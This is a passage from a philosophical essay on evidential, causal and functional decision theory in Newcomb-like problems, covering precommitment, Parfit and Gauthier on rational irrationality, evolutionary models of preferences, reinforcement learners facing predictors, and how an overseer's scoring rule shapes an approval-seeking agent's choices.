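An EDT agent won't always agree with a causal reasoner, even if she learns everything she needs to know about herself. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem in which Death waits for a traveller in Damascus or Aleppo, depending on where he predicts she will be. The traveller is in Damascus. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and going to Aleppo subtracts 1. According to one causal theory, she should leave the choice to a device that sends her to Aleppo with a probability of 0.474. But if the two conditional probabilities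 in Huttegger's model move towards each other at the same speed, an EDT agent who starts out believing that Death predicts correctly 99% of the time becomes certain that she will stay. With other starting beliefs, she becomes certain that she will leave. The model gives the causal answer only if the probabilities change in a very particular way.

David Lewis made a more basic objection to the tickle defence. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knew herself completely would never face a Newcomb problem. But most agents, he argued, don't know exactly how strong their desires are, or are partly moved by something other than their beliefs and desires, and decision theory should apply to them too. Huttegger replies that every decision theory, including CDT, idealises, and that it is fair to compare the theories at their best. He argues that an agent who believes hidden factors influence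 her choice doesn't regard herself as acting with integrity, by which he means acting purely on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts.

This is a reasonable reply if the question is which theory gives better advice. It is less helpful if we want to know what an EDT agent will do, because an excellent predictor may well know things about her that she doesn't. Huttegger accepts that she may take one box if enough of the correlation remains after she deliberates.

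Prelec and Bodner's model even requires the kind of ignorance that Eells rules out. Their ex-smoker learns about herself from her choice only because she can't tell in advance how strong her inclination is. If she knew, she would learn nothing about herself from smoking the cigarette, and she would have no reason to abstain for the sake of her self-image. Likewise, if the man who enjoys an hour of hope already knew what his desires implied about box B, taking one box wouldn't make him any more hopeful.

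The decision rule raises a similar problem. As Khan notes, Eells assumed that the common cause doesn't work by changing the rule the agent follows. But suppose the predictor fills box B for everyone who follows EDT. An EDT agent who knows this, and knows her own rule, will conclude that the box is probably full whatever she does, and take both boxes. The predictor will then be wrong about her. To be reliable, the predictor has to detect something the agent doesn't know about herself. So two EDT agents with the same utility function can choose differently in Newcomb's problem because one knows herself better.

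## Would a causal reasoner choose to become a non-causal one?

A causal reasoner would often choose to change how it decides, because people who can predict its choices would then treat it better. It could do this without changing what it wants. It would adopt a rule that agrees with FDT when a prediction depends on the change it has made, and with CDT otherwise. It would have no reason to adopt EDT or FDT in full. Philosophers disagree about whether the acts that follow from such a change are rational, and about whether FDT is really a theory of which commitments to make.

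### Two dates for the same prediction

Clara is a causal reasoner who wants only money. On Wednesday she will face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% reliable. On Monday someone offers her a free pill that would make her take one box. The pill would change only how she chooses between boxes, without making her care less about money or feel proud of leaving it behind.

Suppose the predictor will examine Clara's brain on Tuesday. The pill would then affect what the predictor finds, and so how much money goes in box B. If Clara takes the pill, she can expect $990,000, and if she doesn't, $11,000. EDT gives the same figures for one-boxing and two-boxing, but here they are the causal expected utilities of taking and refusing the pill. CDT therefore recommends taking the pill at any price below $979,000.

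Now suppose the predictor examined Clara on Sunday. The pill can't change what is in box B, so taking it would only cost her the $1,000. CDT therefore recommends refusing, even if the predictor could foresee on Sunday whether she would take the pill. In that case, taking it would be good news about what is in the box, but a causal reasoner ignores good news that her act doesn't cause.

Clara may not know which day the predictor chose. The pill gains her $979,000 if the examination is still to come and loses her $1,000 otherwise, so she should take it if the probability that the examination is still to come is above 1/980, even if she is almost sure that it has already happened.

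A better pill would make Clara take one box if the predictor examined her after she took the pill, and both boxes if it examined her before. As long as she will know the date of the examination by Wednesday, a causal reasoner would choose this pill, because it does as well as the first one against Tuesday's predictor and earns $1,000 more against Sunday's.

### What Clara becomes

Some writers on FDT call an agent like this "son of CDT". They usually say it takes account of correlations formed after the change and ignores older ones. The date isn't quite the right test, because a prediction made after the pill may not depend on it. Suppose that on Tuesday the predictor examines only an essay about Newcomb's problem that Clara wrote at college. The pill can't change that essay, so on Monday Clara has no causal reason to become someone who leaves the thousand for this predictor.

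The same test applies to twins. If someone copies Clara on Tuesday, the copy will have whatever rule she adopted on Monday. By adopting a rule of staying silent with later copies, she causes both of them to stay silent, and each serves one year instead of five. But if the copying took place on Sunday, nothing she does to herself on Monday changes the copy. Confessing shortens her sentence whatever the copy does, so she adopts a rule of confessing. The copy reasons in the same way about her, and they serve five years each. (If they could show each other their new rules, each could gain by adopting a rule of staying silent with anyone who had the same rule.)

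| | EDT | FDT | Clara after her change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, prediction unaffected by the change | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction affected by the change | one box | one box | one box |
| Transparent version, both boxes full, prediction affected | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Blackmail, near-perfect prediction unaffected | pay | refuse | pay |
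| Blackmail, near-perfect prediction affected | pay | refuse | refuse |

When the boxes are transparent, Clara differs from an EDT agent because she chose her policy before she saw the million, when a policy of leaving the thousand still made her more likely to see it. An EDT agent who thought about this problem in advance would want to change too. Clara differs from an FDT agent whenever her choice of policy can't affect the prediction. For example, a blackmailer who predicted her behavior before Monday can still extort money from her.

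Defenders of FDT regard this last feature as a flaw. They see no principled reason to treat two equally good predictors differently because one did her work before Monday, and they think Clara does so only because she started from CDT. A causal decision theorist would reply that Clara could not have influenced the earlier predictor. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think that influence is what matters.

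### Rational irrationality

On Wednesday Clara leaves $1,000 that she could have taken, which is a mistake by CDT's standard. Taking the pill may still have been rational. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He was discussing the theory that the rational act is the one that will be best for oneself, but his argument applies equally well to CDT.

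In Parfit's main example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man opens it, the robber may kill them all anyway to avoid being identified. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. "Go ahead," he says. "I love my children. So please kill them." Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational but that the man's actions under its influence are not. The man still loves his children, so the drug has changed how he acts on his preferences, not the preferences themselves.

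Parfit also has an example in which the useful irrationality comes from a preference. Kate's strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and it drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes only her own happiness gives her reason to act, so she thinks overworking like this is irrational. But she would be less happy overall if she cared less about her books, because her work would bore her. So it would be irrational for her to get rid of this desire, even though it makes her act irrationally.

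A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should stop believing it. Advocates of FDT object to CDT on the grounds that a causal reasoner would choose to give it up. Parfit's reply to objections of this kind is that being believed isn't the aim of a theory of rationality, so a self-effacing theory can still be correct. This is a good defence of CDT as a standard for judging acts, but it doesn't help us decide which procedure an agent should use, since CDT itself often recommends a different one.

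Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a different argument for one-boxing. He imagined a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies the one-boxer Irene only for her choice, and he thought a rational person should never be in that position. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, denies that Rachel envies the choice. She would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor makes its prediction, and then unexpectedly take both boxes.

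### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier thought that acts like Clara's could be fully rational. His "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she would gain by cheating. Suppose keeping an agreement costs each person $100 and gives the other $300. A constrained maximiser whom others trust gains $200. Someone who intends to cheat gains $300 if she deceives her partner, and nothing if he sees through her and refuses to deal. If she deceives him less than two-thirds of the time, she does worse on average than the constrained maximiser. Gauthier believed that most people can't hide their intentions well enough to do better by cheating.

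A constrained maximiser keeps her original preferences but has a different standard of rational choice. Gauthier's slogan, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), is "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". By this standard, a disposition is rational if no alternative would serve the agent better, and an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. After taking the pill, Clara could still think that leaving the thousand was a mistake, but a constrained maximiser would not.

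Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) tests this standard with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which he uses to enslave the other. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, so the bomber stops threatening him. One day the bomber forgets this change and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. It was rational for the slave to acquire his disposition, but it seems absurd to say that he should now ignore this threat.

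Gauthier at first accepted that refusing the coconut would be rational, and later weakened his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of it, which also give different advice in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has filled the box:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if you have reason to believe that | Coconut | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would make your life better (judged when you acquired it) | refuse, and die | one box |
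| acquiring it did make your life better (judged now) | hand it over, unless the disposition once saved your life | one box |
| having it now is making your life better | hand it over | both boxes |

The version in the bottom row avoids the absurd result, but it no longer supports what Gauthier wanted to defend. Once your partner has done her part, and if nobody will find out what you do, being trustworthy only makes you worse off. The same is true of a disposition to one-box once the money is in the box.

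Another of Gauthier's arguments came from a dispute with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational if the intention would prevent an attack, but he thought retaliating would be irrational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. According to Parfit, the intention alone is enough for the policy to succeed, and the acts are an unwelcome side effect. Clara's case fits this description, since she gets her million because of what the predictor found on Tuesday, and nothing she does on Wednesday helps to produce it. With a perfect predictor, however, nobody gets the million without the unwelcome act, so the distinction would not help someone hoping to have one without the other.

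Even if people who believe in Gauthier's standard do better, that also wouldn't show that the standard is true. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. People would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

### Changing only the plan

Clara might not need a pill if she could decide on Monday to take one box on Wednesday. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) casts doubt on this. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get paid, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

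Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. If you intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, you will be $990,000 better off than if you never intend to. But by the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will cost you $10,000 in both cases. You can work this out before midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination and Newcomb's Puzzle* attributes the instability of the intention to the person's own rationality, since only someone who can think through the consequences has this problem.

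The billionaire is asking you to change your plan without changing your preferences or your standard of rational choice, and it seems that a causal reasoner can't do this at will. You could bet a friend a large sum that you will drink the toxin, but the bet would work by giving you a new causal reason to drink it.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) describes an agent who could earn the million without a bet. A "resolute" chooser adopts the best available plan and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. She drinks the toxin because that is part of a plan worth $990,000. Adopting the plan doesn't change her preferences about money and illness. She can stick to it because, by her standard of rational choice, an earlier plan is a reason to act. Greene quotes McClennen's description of his book as a "brief for rationality as a positive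 capacity, not a liability".

In response to Gauthier's version of this idea, Parfit asks why anyone should stick to a plan when doing so no longer brings any benefit. A resolute chooser can answer that people who reopen the question every time can't make such plans. That is a reason to want to be resolute, but Parfit would say it doesn't make drinking the toxin rational. A resolute chooser who judges plans by their effects also makes the same choices as Clara. She takes one box if she formed her plan before the predictor examined her, and both boxes if she could only plan afterwards.

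### Judging dispositions from the start

An agent that already judges its dispositions instead of its acts wouldn't need to take a pill or make a plan. Justin Fisher defends a theory of this kind in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, which he presents as a repair of Gauthier's theory. Fisher's theory changes the standard of rational choice but not the agent's preferences. It counts a disposition's effects from some point before the prediction, so it recommends one-boxing even against the predictor who examined Clara on Sunday. It is harder to apply if the predictor worked from the state of the world before the agent was born, when the agent had no dispositions.

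Fisher admits that intuitions about particular cases don't show whether his theory is better than CDT. He defends it by arguing that it serves more of the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality.

Greene compares the two standards to experiments. If we hold the prediction fixed and vary only the act, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than if they had taken only one. If we vary people's decision theory and let accurate predictions follow, one-boxers tend to get a million dollars and two-boxers a thousand. Both experiments measure causal effects on how much money people get. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about what is valuable and what causes what, and still disagree about whether to assess acts or decision theories.

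The best disposition to have depends on who is rewarding it. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon gives a million to agents with a two-boxing disposition. Clara would refuse the one-boxing pill if she expected to meet this demon instead of the usual predictor. Schwarz expects defenders of FDT to call the case unfair, but he doesn't see why it is any less fair than the original. The case shows that the success of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem can't by itself establish that one-boxing is the best disposition.

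### Is FDT a theory of commitment?

Some people who find FDT's advice absurd as an account of rational choice would accept it as an account of what to commit to. MacAskill, for instance, suggests that if FDT is about the best procedure, it isn't really a rival to CDT and EDT. In another of Parfit's cases, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. A selfish causal reasoner who can't hide his intentions will be left to die, and would bind himself to pay if he could.

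Suppose someone resolves that, from today, she will do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. She pays the driver and refuses blackmail. She even takes the box with the bomb in MacAskill's example, if she would earlier have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying to save $100. FDT recommends the same actions. But she pays the driver to keep her commitment, and she can agree with a causal decision theorist that paying does her no good once she is safely in town.

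This reading makes FDT easier to accept, but it leaves out part of the theory. A commitment that Clara makes on Monday can't affect what a predictor did on Sunday, yet FDT still tells her to take one box. To match FDT, she would have to honour commitments that she never made but would have made given the chance. The difference may seldom matter in practice, since hardly anyone has been the subject of a very accurate prediction, but FDT's advocates don't limit the theory to cases that actually come up.

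The dispute between CDT and FDT also arises over which commitments to make. When Clara and her Sunday copy each decide what to commit to, under CDT each should commit to confessing, because neither can affect the other's commitment, whereas under FDT each should commit to silence, because the same procedure is choosing both commitments. An agent therefore needs a decision theory to choose its commitments, and FDT is partly a theory of how to choose them.

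Many advocates of FDT reject the reading for another reason. They think something is wrong with a standard if it classes an act as irrational but also makes you wish you had bound yourself to do it. Their critics think it can't be rational to do what you know for certain will make things worse. Both principles are appealing, but the transparent Newcomb problem shows that no theory can satisfy both. An agent that never knowingly makes things worse takes the visible thousand, even though it would have wanted to bind itself beforehand to leave it.

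### A chance to change back

Suppose that on Wednesday morning, after the predictor has set up the boxes, someone offers Clara a free antidote to her pill. If the pill changed only how she chooses between boxes, she still decides about pills causally. She works out that the antidote is worth $1,000, swallows it and takes both boxes. But the predictor would probably have foreseen this on Tuesday and left box B empty, so Clara would have gained nothing from the pill. On Monday she should therefore insist on a pill that also makes her refuse antidotes.

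She could instead have taken a pill that gave her a new desire. If the desire is to avoid feeling ashamed, as Daniel's is, she will accept the antidote, because it lets her take both boxes without shame. But if she now objects to the act of taking both boxes, and would give up $1,500 to avoid it, she will refuse. The antidote would lead her to take both boxes for a gain of only $1,000, which by her current values isn't enough.

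| Agent | Response to a free chance to change back |
|---|---|
| Clara, with a new rule for boxes only | accepts, then takes both boxes |
| Clara, with a new rule that also covers antidotes | refuses |
| Causal reasoner who wants to avoid feeling ashamed | accepts, then takes both boxes |
| Causal reasoner who objects to taking both boxes | refuses |
| Parfit's drugged father, while the drug lasts | could do either, whatever he wants |
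| Someone who has only formed an intention, as in Kavka's puzzle | changes her mind |
| Constrained maximiser | refuses, or accepts if the disposition has to be useful now |
| Resolute chooser who planned before the prediction | refuses |
| Fisher's agent | refuses |
| EDT or FDT agent, with opaque boxes | refuses to become a causal reasoner |

Parfit argues that even Gauthier's agent should drop a disposition that has become disastrous, because agents who drop such dispositions fare better. This is plausible in the island case, where the bomber's lapse was very unlikely. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would detect the agent's willingness to drop the disposition, and the agent would not get the million.

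Clara and the causal reasoner who objects to taking both boxes refuse the antidote for different reasons. Clara refuses because people who would accept it usually find box B empty. If the predictor could not have foreseen the offer, and had filled the box assuming nobody would make one, being willing to accept it would cost Clara nothing. Under the best rule she could have adopted on Monday, she would therefore take the antidote and the extra $1,000. The other agent would still refuse, because he objects to taking both boxes whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

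## Do evolution and training change the way of deciding or the preferences?

Evolution and training can change either how agents decide or what they prefer. In one model of natural selection, one-boxing spreads because people calculate expected utility in a new way, while in another, cooperation spreads because people come to want something new. Selection depends on what agents do and how others treat them, so a decision rule and a preference do equally well if they lead to the same choices and the same treatment. When circumstances vary, the choices and treatment often differ. With artificial agents, the decision theory may also be in the reward rather than in the agent.

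### Selection among decision rules

Economists often study how preferences evolve using the indirect-evolution approach. In this approach, an inherited trait leads people to make certain choices, the choices earn material payoffs, and traits that earn more become more common. The trait is usually a preference, but *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) applies the approach to ways of calculating expected utility.

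In Albert and Heiner's model, predictors meet other people in random pairs and play a version of Newcomb's problem with them. Each predictor can see which of two types the other person is. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utilities, and they take one box. People who follow the "Disconnection Principle" ignore their predictability and take both boxes. Selection in the model favours the backtrackers.

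Suppose more money means more offspring, and predictors identify a person's type correctly 99% of the time. Backtrackers then earn $990,000 on average and two-boxers earn $11,000. These are the same figures as EDT's, but here they are the average earnings of two groups of people. If predictors could not identify types at all, both groups would find the same amount in box B on average, and the two-boxers would earn $1,000 more.

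A person's type affects the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can accept this result, as with Clara's pill, without thinking that one-boxing is rational. Albert and Heiner likewise use an explicit causal analysis to argue that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

The model also doesn't show that evolution would produce one-boxers by changing their decision rule, because it contains no causal reasoners who one-box out of shame, as Daniel does. If predictors could recognise Daniel as a one-boxer, he would earn as much as a backtracker. Selection would then favour both over two-boxers but wouldn't favour either over the other.

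### Selection among preferences

Alger and Weibull instead keep the way of deciding fixed and let selection act only on utility functions. Everyone in their model chooses whatever maximises their own utility, given correct beliefs about how common each type of utility function is and what people of that type do. People from a large population meet in pairs and play a game in which both have the same options. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences or choose a partner, and types that earn higher material payoffs spread.

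The result depends on how often people meet others of their own type. Suppose that nearly everyone in a population has one type (the "residents") and a few have another (the "mutants"). Alger and Weibull define the index of assortativity, σ (sigma), as

σ = P(meeting a resident | being a resident) − P(meeting a resident | being a mutant),

in the limit as mutants become very rare. In that limit a resident almost always meets another resident, so σ is just the probability that a mutant meets another mutant. If people meet completely at random, σ is 0. If siblings interact and one parent carries a rare mutation, a child who inherits it has a one in two chance that a given sibling did too, so σ is 1/2.

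Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable type is *homo moralis* with a degree of morality κ equal to σ. The reasoning is short. Suppose that residents do x and rare mutants do y. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y).

This is also the utility that *homo moralis* with κ = σ would get from doing y. If the residents have that utility function, they have already chosen the x that maximizes it, so no mutant can do better by choosing differently.

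Consider two siblings who share a garden like Mara and Tom's, where each hour of work is worth $4 to both of them and x hours cost the worker x² dollars in effort. *Homo moralis* then works 2(1 + κ) hours, whatever it expects its sibling to do. With σ at 1/2, the average payoffs are:

| Residents | Rare mutants | Residents earn | Mutants earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, 2 hours | 3 hours | $12 | $13 |
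| κ = 1/2, 3 hours | 2 hours | $15 | $14 |
| κ = 1/2, 3 hours | 4 hours | $15 | $14 |
| κ = 1, 4 hours | 3 hours | $16 | $17 |

Selfish people do worse than mutants who work a little harder. A population made up entirely of fully moral people is the richest, but mutants who work a little less do better than the others in it. Only the three-hour workers do at least as well as any mutants who appear among them.

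In Alger and Weibull's model, selfishness is stable if people meet at random, as earlier economists had found for preferences that nobody can observe. Departures from selfishness require a link between a person's type and how others treat them. That link comes from assortative matching in Alger and Weibull's model and from the predictors' ability to see types in Albert and Heiner's.

A later paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that the theorem fails if players can randomise in equilibrium, or if the two players can do different things in equilibrium. If they can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism with a weight of σ on the other player's payoff.

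This makes no difference in the garden, where an altruist who gives her sibling's payoff half the weight of her own also works three hours. It matters in games like the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where altruism and morality can recommend different choices. *Homo moralis* maximises the same formula as a selfish EDT agent, but an altruist doesn't. The criticism therefore weakens any argument that uses Alger and Weibull's theorem to show that evolution favours people who choose as EDT recommends.

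### Correlation and Jeffrey's formula

There is a more direct link between selection and EDT. Biologists who assume random pairing can calculate a type's average success from how common each type is in the population. If like tends to meet like, they have to use the types that it actually meets. The average success of behaviour B is then

Fitness(B) = Σ P(A | B) × fitness of B when the partner does A,

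where P(A | B) is the share of B's partners who do A. This is Jeffrey's formula for desirability, with fitness in place of desirability and frequencies in place of credences. Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, concluded that Jeffrey's theory is the correct framework for evolutionary game theory with correlated players.

Suppose some people always stay silent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, others always confess, and a shorter prison sentence means more offspring. If people meet their own kind with probability *m*, those who stay silent serve 10 − 9*m* years on average and those who confess serve 5*m*. Silence spreads when *m* is above 5/7, the same threshold above which an EDT agent would stay silent.

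Biologists use the formula to work out how well a type does on average. The creatures needn't calculate anything, and even bacteria could satisfy the formula, so this doesn't show that evolution produces EDT agents.

Selection can even work against EDT. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Suppose also that a separate mutation makes people follow EDT and, setting aside Eells's argument, they therefore quit smoking. Quitting doesn't change how often they get cancer. If smoking had even a slight benefit, such as company, they would have fewer offspring than people who kept smoking. A new decision rule benefits from a correlation only if having the rule changes how others treat its owner, or if people with the rule tend to have partners who share it. Neither condition holds in the smoking case.

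### Can selection distinguish a rule from a preference?

If two types always make the same choices and others treat them alike, selection can't favour one over the other. Alger and Weibull point out that if enough types are possible, no type is stable against all the others, because some mutants will behave exactly like the residents and earn the same, so their theorem covers stability only against types that behave differently. They also show that, in games where *homo moralis* with κ = σ has a single best reply to its own behaviour, selection among fixed strategies leads to the same behaviour as selection among preferences.

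A sibling who works three hours in the garden might therefore be any of the following:

- *homo moralis* with κ at 1/2
- an altruist who gives her sibling half weight
- a selfish EDT agent who thinks there is a one in two chance that her sibling will copy her
- someone who has simply inherited a habit of working three hours.

Changing the circumstances distinguishes some of these mechanisms. If an hour's work becomes worth $6 to each sibling, selection favors working four and a half hours. Everyone on the list makes this change except the creature of habit. When Ruth and Daniel both know that the predictor just tosses a coin, Ruth earns $1,000 more than Daniel, whose shame is fixed. Over enough generations, people like Ruth would replace people like Daniel. But her advantage comes from having a flexible mechanism rather than a rigid one. A causal reasoner whose shame varied with the predictor's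 reliability in just the right way could keep up with her.

EDT and *homo moralis* also differ if agents must have accurate beliefs. Suppose everyone is a selfish EDT agent who knows that nearly everyone reasons as she does. Each then treats her own choice as almost conclusive evidence of what her sibling will choose, and works four hours. As the table shows, rare mutants who work three hours earn more. An EDT agent would work three hours only if she thought her sibling would copy her half the time, which is a large underestimate once her type is common. *Homo moralis* avoids this problem because its κ is a taste, so it stays at 1/2 however common the type becomes.

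The matching formulas therefore do not make the two equivalent under selection. An agent using a non-causal theory responds to the correlation between its own choice and its partner's, whereas the stable degree of morality depends on the correlation a rare mutant would face. FDT agents would have the same difficulty in the garden unless they could tell when a partner was following a different procedure. *FDT in an evolutionary environment* reports that FDT does well in several classical games, but how well it would do against a particular rival depends on which agents meet and what each can detect.

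### Repeating what has paid

An agent can also change within its lifetime. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour acts that were followed by higher rewards. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argues that this procedure results in EDT.

That could happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the program faces the problem thousands of times, with a new prediction each time, and occasionally chooses at random. It keeps a running average of the money that has followed each option. If the predictor foresees each choice, including the random ones, with 99% reliability, the averages approach $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The program learns to take one box without using any concept of evidence or causation.

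The outcome is different if the predictor can't foresee the random choices. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study a predictor who knows only the program's policy, the probability that it will choose each option. They think this is more realistic for artificial agents, since someone with a program's source code might learn those probabilities without knowing how a particular random draw will come out.

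In this version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds 5 units of reward and box B holds either 10 or nothing. The chance that box B is full equals the chance that the program would take only box B.

| Chance of taking one box | Average reward after taking one | Average reward after taking both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
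| 0% | 0 (if it ever tried) | 5 | 5 |

Whatever its current policy, the program earns 5 more by taking both boxes, so it learns to do so more often. Box B is then full less often, and the average payoffs for both options fall. The program never learns that its own choices cause the decline, because taking both boxes still earns more at each stage. It ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

The second program still compares the average rewards that follow each act, as EDT would, but it does so among trials in which its policy was nearly the same. Once the policy is fixed, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction. This is the tickle defence again, with the policy in place of the agent's beliefs and desires. The same learning procedure can therefore produce a one-boxer or a two-boxer, depending on what the predictor can foresee.

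Bell and colleagues prove a result about programs that learn a value for each act. If such a program keeps exploring, learns accurate values and increasingly picks the act it values most, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that selects only acts that are best if the program follows that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

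A program that stops exploring can escape this result. If it is taking one box when it stops trying the alternative, it never gets the evidence that would change its behaviour, and it can go on taking one box forever. Some programs never settle on a choice. When Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can't do that, so it keeps switching between them.

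Programs can also learn values for whole policies. Suppose a program tries "always take one box" for a hundred rounds and "always take both" for another hundred, and the predictor knows the policy each time. The program will average 10 with the first policy and 5 with the second, so it will choose the first. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work on learning in such problems mostly used this design, and found that the learner ends up with whichever available policy has the highest evidential expected utility. The designer has changed only what gets a value, not the reward or the boxes, so the program decides differently but has the same goal.

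Bell and colleagues think that self-driving cars face a problem of this kind. In a trial, a car might choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving appears to prevent accidents while adding little travel time. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers learn this and start cutting in front of them. The trial couldn't reveal this effect of a careful policy because it measured only the effects of individual careful acts.

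Bell and colleagues' theorems cover only fairly simple learners. They don't settle what happens with methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models. A later paper, *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), covers a wider range of problems. It describes environments that keep a copy of the agent and respond to what it would have done under a different history, such as one in which it had never received any reward. Bell and colleagues' environments are the special case in which only the latest observation differs. One-boxing is the optimal strategy in the formal versions of Newcomb's problem that both papers allow, but an ordinary learner might not reach it.

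### A decision theory in the reward

So far the reward has been the money in the boxes. A designer might instead have an overseer watch an agent and score its actions. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent that cares only about its score. The overseer wants the agent to make money, and scores each choice by her estimate of how much money it has made.

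The agent uses a decision theory to decide which choice will get the best score, and the overseer uses one to estimate the money. Which of the two determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer can see.

Suppose first that the overseer sees the money. She doesn't need to estimate anything, so the score is just the amount she sees. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one, whichever decision theory the overseer uses.

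Now suppose the money goes into an account she can't see, so she has to score the agent on its choice alone. If she uses EDT's formula and thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, she scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. The agent's choice does cause its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If she uses CDT's formula, she gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, so even an EDT agent takes both.

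| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | both boxes | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |

An overseer who believes in CDT and sees only the agent's choice has to choose between giving accurate scores and encouraging what she regards as the right choice. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees with EDT that it has probably made a million, because conditional probabilities are the right way to estimate what has already happened. But if she scores the agent on that basis, she will teach it to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake.

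A CDT agent with an EDT overseer who sees only its choice is a real example of u\*, the utility function made up of EDT's values. That function seemed artificial because someone would have to recalculate it whenever the evidence changed, which the overseer does here. If she learns that the predictor has become less accurate, she changes the scores, and the agent follows them without changing how it decides.

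The agent follows CDT in pursuit of a high score, while the agent and overseer together follow EDT in pursuit of money. Both descriptions are correct, and we can check each of them. If we replace the overseer with one who uses CDT's formula, the agent starts taking both boxes, although nothing inside it has changed. It also takes both boxes if we let the original overseer see the money. An agent that itself followed EDT would still take one box after this second change.

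If designers want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent, she should score the agent's choice before she sees how things turned out. Oesterheld notes that her scores will then be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she will see both the choice and its results, designers need to make sure that she and the agent have the same decision theory.

The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation and wants a high score, so we can learn little from it about what training would produce. A program that gets high scores for taking one box might come to want high scores, but it might just as easily develop a habit of taking one box, or something like Daniel's distaste for taking both. All three would earn the same scores during training, but they would lead to different choices if the overseer later started to reward two-boxing or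 went away.

### Training language models

Some recent work on training language models bears on the difference between a preference and a decision rule. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to change a preference. They wrote first-person descriptions of a character who is cautious with money and other resources, and trained four models to answer as they would with such a description in the prompt. The character would take a certain $40 over a coin toss for $100, but would take the coin toss over a certain $37.

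Dhoot and colleagues then tested whether other tendencies had changed, including the models' views on Newcomb-like problems. On average, agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with CDT rose in three. They describe the models' decision theory as relatively unchanged. A small shift could also be a side effect of the training method. For instance, training on control descriptions affected how decisive the models' preferences were at least as much as training on cautious ones did.

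Dhoot and colleagues suggest that moving towards CDT suits a cautious agent. An EDT agent might think that many copies of it face similar gambles and will choose as it does. If a thousand copies each toss a coin for $100, they will almost certainly win about $50,000 in total, so the gamble may no longer seem risky.

This explanation doesn't fit the kind of caution they trained, at least if the agent cares about the total that its copies win. With the utility function they used, one coin toss is worth about $38 and a thousand independent tosses are worth about $38,000, so the agent should still prefer a certain $40 for each copy. The explanation would fit an agent that cared about the average its copies won, since the average of a thousand tosses is very nearly $50.

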